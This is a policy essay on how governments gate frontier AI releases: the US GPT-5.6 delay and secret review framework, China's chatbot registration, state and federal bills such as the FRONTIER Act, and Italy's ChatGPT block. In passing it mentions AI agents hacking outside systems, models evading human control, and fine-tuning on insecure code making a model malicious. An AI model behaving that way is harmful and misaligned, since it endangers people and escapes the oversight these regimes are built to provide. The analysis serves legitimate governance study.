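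OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release, writing that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But Altman publicly announced the preview as "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so caution alone does not explain the delay.

During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on July 7 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

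The government may have influenced the model as well as its release date. Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with officials, but he did not give details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The changes could have been important new safeguards or small adjustments to the launch plan, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether the thirteen days made GPT-5.6 safer.

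OpenAI argued in its announcement that a process like this should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. By July 9, Altman was more supportive. He said government testing was good, provided the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next model to go through it more smoothly.

### The framework nobody can read

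The administration says it finished the framework on August 1, the order's 60-day deadline. Three days later it met with AI companies to go through it. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to know the details. The White House did not plan to show the framework to anyone else, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

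What outsiders know about its contents comes mostly from people who attended or heard about those meetings. A second report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), gives these details:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
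- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, instead of early versions.

The framework excludes open models and expressly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. This is a strange gap if the aim is to catch dangerous models in time, because nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release would matter most for open models. They were probably left out because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and because the administration wanted American companies to keep publishing open ones.

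Testing models when they are nearly finished lets testers see something close to what the public will get. But by then the company will have been using the model internally, perhaps for months, and the reported terms do not cover that period.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the administration is relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). As of October 13, the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

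This makes it very hard to follow what has happened to later models. GPT-5.6 is a documented case of a delay, and of changes if Altman's remark is right, but it came before the framework existed. The reporting on GPT-5.6 and on the framework's launch includes no outright refusal, but that is weak evidence that refusals don't happen. A company whose model got a bad reception from the government could quietly postpone it, and neither side would have much reason to announce why.

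The testing body has also become less visible. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026). In November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that officials at the Commerce centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders have less reason to trust a decision to clear or delay a model if the people who assess its dangers answer to those negotiating with its developer.

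A columnist at Semafor was more relaxed, arguing that the secrecy is a mistake but that the government has not yet worked out a system to conceal. That may well be true, but it would not help a developer much, since vague rules leave officials as much freedom as secret ones.

### The September accord and its auditors

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later reports name SpaceX instead of xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball's article is headlined *White House, major AI developers reach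 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company is now expected to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, both by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

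As reported, neither the accord nor the December schedule gives anyone the power to stop a release. The internal teams work for management. The company hires the outside auditors, whose reported task is to monitor. An auditor who found something alarming could tell the company, and perhaps its board, but the company could still launch the model.

Auditors could still affect releases indirectly. Commerce acted against Fable 5 after a warning from Amazon, and an auditor with good access might give officials a better-founded one. That depends on whether, and under what conditions, auditors may take their findings to the government.

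### Is this licensing in practice?

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, was among the first to call the new arrangements licensing. When Trump signed the June order, Ball argued that its supposedly voluntary testing programme was an involuntary system of preapproval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, he wrote that events had proven him right. He deserves some credit for making the prediction before the evidence came in. The journalist Timothy Lee reached a similar view three days later in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), arguing that the treatment of OpenAI showed the government had not merely singled out Anthropic.

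The fullest case comes from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the steps together are in effect a licensing system, because the administration now determines what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. Adam Conner wrote both this piece and the October article in Lawfare, so the two should count as one person's view.

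The administration rejects the description. After Axios reported the green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official added that the June order bars mandatory licensing and that any testing or meetings are voluntary.

The reply is mostly right about the law, since OpenAI would have broken no known rule by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But OpenAI said it was accepting the limited preview because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which is hard to reconcile with a free choice. If OpenAI had been free to launch that day, launching would have been the quickest path to broad availability. Waiting was quicker only if OpenAI expected something worse to happen if it went ahead.

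It did not have to look far for an example. Commerce had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier. Suppose that waiting costs a company an amount $D$, that a forced withdrawal would cost it $L$, and that the company puts the probability of a withdrawal at $p$ if it refuses to wait. Leaving aside everything else, it should wait whenever

$$D < pL.$$

If the company would lose ten times as much from a withdrawal as from a delay, it should agree to wait once it thinks refusing has more than a one in ten chance of leading to a withdrawal. The loss from a withdrawal probably is much larger, because by then customers have built products on the model and will wonder whether to trust the supplier again. The government doesn't have to threaten anybody if it has recently used its power to force a withdrawal and still has it.

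The legal weakness of the export control matters less here than one might expect, because a company that is sure of winning in court still loses $L$ if the judgment comes months later. Anthropic had a strong case and chose to negotiate. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, describes the same calculation, writing that the process rested on government pressure and on laboratories "likely calculating that resisting costs more than complying". A request is also safer for the government than an order, because it gives a court much less to rule on. When Legion LegalTech sued over the Anthropic letter, the suit at least concerned a document that a judge could set aside, which is not the case when a company voluntarily delays a release after a phone call.

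Other explanations for OpenAI's compliance may also be partly true. The company wanted good relations with an administration that was still writing the rules, and it may have thought the testing useful. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners in April without a government request, so a staged release does not by itself prove coercion. The strongest evidence against a purely voluntary decision is Lutnick's reported warning, together with Altman's "bad news" remark.

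"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, because the release waited for officials' approval and the company had good reason to fear going ahead without it. The Center for American Progress goes too far when it writes that the green light was "formalizing" government approval, because "green light" was an anonymous source's phrase, which the White House then disowned. It is also too early to apply "de facto licensing" to every release under the August framework, whose workings are mostly secret.

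In some ways the arrangement is harder on companies than a real licence, because licence applicants can normally read the criteria, get a written decision and appeal against it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted. De Mooy points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as encryption key length, with secret methods of assessment. The NSA could likewise keep its tests classified but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, so that developers would know in advance whether a model was likely to be covered.

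De Mooy also wants a company to be free to release its model once the 30 days run out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. Under most licensing laws, by contrast, a company that hears nothing has to keep waiting. Her rule would do a lot to make the framework voluntary in practice, because an official who wanted more time would have to issue an order that a court could review.

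The informality is also a problem for the public. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, as a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because there are no published criteria for choosing partners. A company could also refuse. If officials then hesitated to send another letter, because the evidence was thin or a court had ruled against the first one, the company would release the model on schedule even if it was dangerous.

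## Approval before release by law: China's rules and US proposals

A chatbot must pass a government security review before a company can offer it to the public in mainland China. The Chinese government has published the rules and much of the test, whereas American officials improvised theirs for GPT-5.6.

### How a chatbot gets registered in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Article 17 requires a review of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the public. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model, use it internally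 or sell it abroad without this review.

The process has four steps:

1. The company tests its own service against a technical standard and writes a security assessment.
2. It applies to the CAC's provincial office with the assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents, put their own questions to the model and send the file to the CAC in Beijing.
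4. If the CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list and issues a filing number.

Under the 2024 version of the standard, reviewers must read a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 98 percent of the sample must be acceptable. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 percent of a large sample of answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The second limit is meant to stop companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult. A national standard based on this one took effect in November 2025.

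The first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Other risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy. The review therefore mostly tests what content a model will generate, and a model that is dangerously good at breaking into computers could probably pass it.

By its own count, the CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It doesn't publish refusals, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate. An app that only calls a registered model goes through a lighter local registration.

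The Measures set no deadline for the whole review. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in July 2024 that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its peers for advice, and passed on the second attempt after months. Even detailed published thresholds evidently leave officials much discretion.

Officials can warn a company that launches without approval, order it to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The CAC can have other agencies block a service run from abroad. It reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a spring 2025 campaign, for faults that included missing registrations. The Measures contain no appeal procedure of their own. A company could challenge a refusal under China's general administrative law, but it would be suing the regulator that has to approve its next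 model.

### What California and New York left out

No American authority has a comparable statutory power. California's legislature came closest in 2024 with SB 1047. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the final bill would mainly have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans and to take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers for damages if they failed to take that care.

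SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state would have had to go to court if it disagreed, so the bill would not have created a licensing system. An earlier draft would have created a state agency for frontier models, but the legislature removed that provision before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

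SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has neither the ban on release nor the shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state can therefore penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't stop a company from writing a weak framework and releasing any model it allows.

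New York's RAISE Act lost the same power after it was signed. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the bar and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The Act takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, finds that across the country the strictest bills have failed, while those that mirror what companies already do have become law.

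### Proposals for a federal veto

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine anyone who deployed a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations without taking part at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could still launch a model after a very poor report. The bill would block only companies that refuse testing.

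In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails tests by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei published the essay on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's models offline.

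Anthropic's accompanying proposal is more cautious than the essay. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, would cover developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not published the required reports or had the required evaluation.
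- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency's power: it might have to sue for any of these remedies, with temporary ones available in an emergency, and it might not be allowed to act on its own view of the risk.

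Under those limits, the agency could not have issued the June order. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 was not an independent evaluation, and Amazon could not have supplied one, because Anthropic would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer and Amazon is an investor. The limits offer good protection against a panicked or partisan regulator, but they would also make an agency wait for an outside evaluator to agree even if its own engineers had found something alarming.

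Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford evaluators more easily than a new one. But the revenue and spending thresholds weaken that suspicion because they exempt nearly every small competitor.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposes compulsory testing without a government veto. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a statutory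 deadline, the developer could launch without penalty.

OpenAI also writes in the blueprint that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. That is hard to reconcile with leaving each deployment decision to the lab, unless publicity is enough to stop a bad deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the lack of a veto in OpenAI's plan as the sharpest difference from Anthropic's, and adds that most of what OpenAI's regime needs to work has yet to be built.

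### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a newer bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the most carefully drafted power. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July, and its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would not require routine approval before release, but the Secretary could issue an order at any stage, including during training.

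The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, certain harmful acts without real human oversight, or a model evading control. "Imminent" is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster need not be close. A Secretary who wanted to act early could rely heavily on that reading.

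If the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, it takes effect immediately. The Secretary should normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too urgent. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days, so a developer that applied on the last day might wait until April 10. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order and share the information behind it. The provisional order lapses by April 15.

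To keep the model offline after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but no court may review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after eighteen days. A shutdown of that length under this bill would end before a court could review whether the evidence was sufficient, and a court might never review it if the Secretary didn't issue a final order.

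The bill would still have improved on the June letter in most respects. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

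It also has a clause to prevent improvised orders. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, and a developer could sue if they tried to bypass it. Officials could still avoid the clause by giving a different reason. For example, they could restrict a model because a foreign intelligence service might use it for ordinary spying, and argue that export law still applied.

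The Secretary would consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that person's agreement, so a political appointee could overrule the technical office. The office's other duties would include writing the detailed rules, reviewing confidential incident reports and licensing the private organisations that assess the largest developers. If one of these organisations found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A critic's post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists these duties and criticises the bill for doing little to establish the office. The complaint seems fair, because using an emergency power well depends on having people who can judge whether there is an emergency.

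| Proposal | What triggers a block | Who decides | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deploying without taking part in testing | Energy Department | None for finishing a test | No special procedure |
| Anthropic | Missing or flawed evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | An agency, perhaps only through a court | None for the evaluation | Fast-track court review |
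| OpenAI | Nothing, since testing cannot block a release | The developer | Fixed by statute; developer may launch if testing is late | None needed |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Order lasts up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | Hearing, then court once there is a final order |

Two other proposals were circulating in Congress by September. Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senators were also negotiating a "duty of care". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary would be able to ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's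 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, and their draft would override state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act would override state law too, but only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names SB 53 and RAISE as laws it would override. The states would lose disclosure rules but no power to stop a release, since neither has one, and the federal government would gain an emergency power to do so.

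The US bills had uncertain prospects at best. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on theirs in September, after swarms of AI agents had hacked into outside systems. But *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November election, and that President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax". LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee in September.

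### Choosing which models to cover

Most of these proposals use the amount of computing in training to identify dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger and is getting worse. In the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Models like it perform better when they are given more time to work on a question, and a count of training operations doesn't measure that improvement.

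The computing used to train a model is also hard to count. If a training run crashes and engineers restart it from an earlier point, the repeated operations could be counted once or twice. The computing that another model used to write the training data could be included or left out. A company near the threshold would have a strong reason to choose whichever method kept its total under the limit.

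Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies that spend a great deal on AI research, whatever the size of each model. Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act go partway by adding tests of revenue and spending, though the Act's emergency power still covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The Act would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. Anthropic anticipates this problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

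### Evidence from drugs and aircraft

American regulators already approve some dangerous products before anyone can sell them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most new drug applications within ten months of accepting them, or six for priority drugs. This review is the last stage of a regulatory process that, by Amodei's estimate, typically takes a drug candidate seven to eight years, most of it spent on trials. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes roughly five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft.

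Either timetable would be far too long for AI models, which developers replace every few months. The FDA's ten-month review is a more useful comparison, because a company could do much of its testing during development. That would still be about ten times as long as the 30 days in the June executive order.

Long reviews do not always catch dangerous faults. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. In October 2018, a MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that about fifteen more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if the problem wasn't fixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China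 grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that.

The FAA acted late even though it had clear legal authority, a crash to investigate and an alarming estimate from its own staff. It had relied on Boeing's assessment, and grounding a successful American product would have been expensive and embarrassing. An AI regulator would be under the same pressures. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the most generous assessor, and suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. The FAA had a closely related problem, because Boeing employed its assessors.

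Excessive caution also leads to deaths, but they are harder to see. If the FDA approves a bad drug, doctors can eventually identify the people it harmed, whereas nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a good drug had come out a year earlier. Amodei takes both errors seriously. In the same essay where he calls for an FAA for AI, he says he wants the FDA to approve drugs faster, because he expects AI to produce more and better drugs.

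The comparison between aircraft and AI fails in several ways. An aircraft type stays much the same after certification, but a developer can change a model's safeguards overnight or connect it to new tools. Aviation engineers have learned what makes an aircraft safe from decades of accident records, while nobody has an agreed test for whether a model will escape human control. And a regulator can ground every 737 MAX because it knows which airlines have them, but it wouldn't know who has copies of a model whose weights anyone can download.

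Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find practices worth copying in drug and nuclear regulation. Drug regulators check a product at several stages instead of once at the end, and nuclear regulators require features that limit an accident once a plant is running. But the FAA, the US aviation regulator, was created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher argue that if an AI system smarter than its regulators causes the disaster, there may be no chance to write the rules afterwards. This is the best argument for requiring approval before release, although it depends on having a test that can recognise such a system by then.

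### Would a licensing law be constitutional?

The first legal objection is that a model is speech, which the First Amendment protects from government restriction in most circumstances. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and two federal courts agreed that his source code was protected expression. The appeals court's reasoning did not extend to object code, because only a machine is meant to read it.

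Mark and Scher think a model's weights, which can be a trillion numbers, resemble object code because people don't use them to discuss ideas. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and debate, and the text that people produce with a model, since the user is speaking through a tool. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either question. They advise assuming that the First Amendment applies and writing a law that would survive a challenge under it.

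A law that makes people get permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which US courts treat with great suspicion. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. In 1979 a district judge stopped a magazine from publishing the supposed design of a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper printed the material, so no higher court decided whether the ruling was correct.

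Courts hold licensing schemes to an easier standard than outright bans on publication. According to Mark and Scher, a licensing scheme that affects speech can survive if it has clear criteria, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The August framework would do badly on clear criteria if it were compulsory, because it is secret. The FRONTIER Act does better, since it defines the danger in writing and puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at the hearing. Its main weakness is that for up to 45 days a developer cannot ask a court to review the evidence. If judges treated a model as speech, they would probably strike down that clause first.

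Opponents can also argue that testing a model for dangerous answers regulates content. Courts uphold content rules only if the government has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher reply by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The precedent fits biological weapons quite well but loss of control less well, because a judge may find that danger too speculative.

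Developers also don't fully control what else changes when they train a model to pass a test. Researchers have found, for example, that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. A company could therefore claim that a narrow safety rule had unintentionally altered lawful speech. Mark and Scher hope that a better understanding of models will reduce the problem, but that is a weak answer for now.

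The other main objection is that an agency, rather than Congress, made the rule. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency cannot decide something of great economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to strike down a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency to move power generation away from coal. An agency that tried to license AI models under an old statute would very likely lose too. Congress could address this by passing a new statute, and any of the bills above would help. Congress also has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion would do that better than a word like "unsafe".

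Since the 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Vague drafting is therefore risky for the regulator as well as the company. If the Commerce Secretary read "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act as broadly as its definition seems to permit, a judge could reject that reading.

Mark and Scher are less worried about due process. They consider the risk negligible if the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because a company can't easily complain of losing a permission it never had.

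Writing the detailed rules may be harder than defending them. A major federal regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment, and up to 90 days in a second White House review. These stages can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules. Mark and Scher note that Congress can exempt an agency from the White House stages, either expressly or by setting a deadline too short for them.

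The Secretary could issue emergency orders under the Act without waiting for any of this. The Secretary would have to apply any published methods for assessing a model, but could issue an order if there were none. The first developer to receive an order might therefore know no more than Anthropic did in June about what its model would have had to do to avoid one.

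## European regulators: Italy's blocks and the AI Act's recall power

Italy's data protection authority has ordered several AI companies to stop handling the data of people in Italy before it had finished investigating them. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country within two days of such an order and brought it back four weeks later with some changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead told the authority in 2025 that European privacy law did not apply to it, and Italians could still use its chatbot on the web ten months after the order. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to have a model recalled across the whole EU and to fine a company that refuses. So far the Commission has only asked companies for information.

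### The block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot can't run without processing its users' data, so a ban on processing Italians' data is in practice a ban on the service in Italy, even though the article doesn't mention AI.

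On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, a machine translation of the order, lists four grounds: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no adequate legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using ChatGPT, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

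Stanzione signed the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases. Such an order is void from the start unless the Garante's board ratifies it at a meeting within thirty days. The board ratified this one on April 8.

The order took effect when OpenAI received it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said by April 1 that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and immediately stop offering ChatGPT there. The European Audiovisual Observatory confirms that OpenAI then blocked users in Italy. OpenAI could comply by blocking one country, whereas the US order of June 2026 depended on nationality, which Anthropic had no way to check.

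OpenAI's managers met the board by video on April 5 and asked it to lift the order. On April 11 the board agreed to suspend the block once OpenAI had met seven conditions, which it set out in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) with a deadline of April 30. OpenAI had to:

- publish an explanation of how it used personal data in training
- show that explanation to users in Italy before they signed up or logged back in
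- let people object to the use of data about them that it had obtained from others
- let people correct false statements about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have their data deleted
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely instead on consent or "legitimate interest", which allows some uses of data without consent
- let users object to training on their own conversations, if it chose legitimate interest
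- ask all users in Italy their age

OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis and told the Garante on April 28 that it had met all seven conditions. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned that evening, 29 days after the order.

The changes were fairly light. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's account, in which the company said it was still researching how to correct false statements and was taking requests by email or through a form in the meantime. The age check relied on whatever date of birth the user typed in. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model.

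Two more conditions had later deadlines, and OpenAI met them less readily once the service was running again. It had to agree on the content of a national information campaign with the Garante and run it by May 15. Instead, it gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two newspapers without consulting the Garante. The Garante objected strongly, and in June it judged OpenAI's revised plans below expectations. OpenAI also had to introduce proper age verification by the end of September. On September 29 it told the Garante that it had hired Yoti, a British company that can estimate age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years.

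### Why the court annulled the fine

The Garante had reserved the right to block ChatGPT again, but on November 2, 2024, nineteen months after the block, it instead fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, had begun training without identifying a legal basis, and had broken the rules on transparency and age checks. It also penalised OpenAI for the earlier campaign that had gone wrong.

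OpenAI appealed to Rome's ordinary court, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had authority over the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, six days before the Italian block. The Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary on February 15, 2024, twenty days after the Garante opened the proceedings that led to the fine. The court accepted that the Garante had been entitled to open the proceedings, but held that it should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

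The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before the Irish authority took over. The court replied that this would make an authority's power depend on how long each violation had lasted, which is often disputed. It preferred the test in a 2019 opinion by the EU's data protection board, under which a case can move to another authority until the one handling it takes its final decision.

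The rule is clear and reduces the risk of two authorities pursuing one company for the same thing. It also lets a company change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office in another country. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. It did not need to, because the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal was enough to decide the case.

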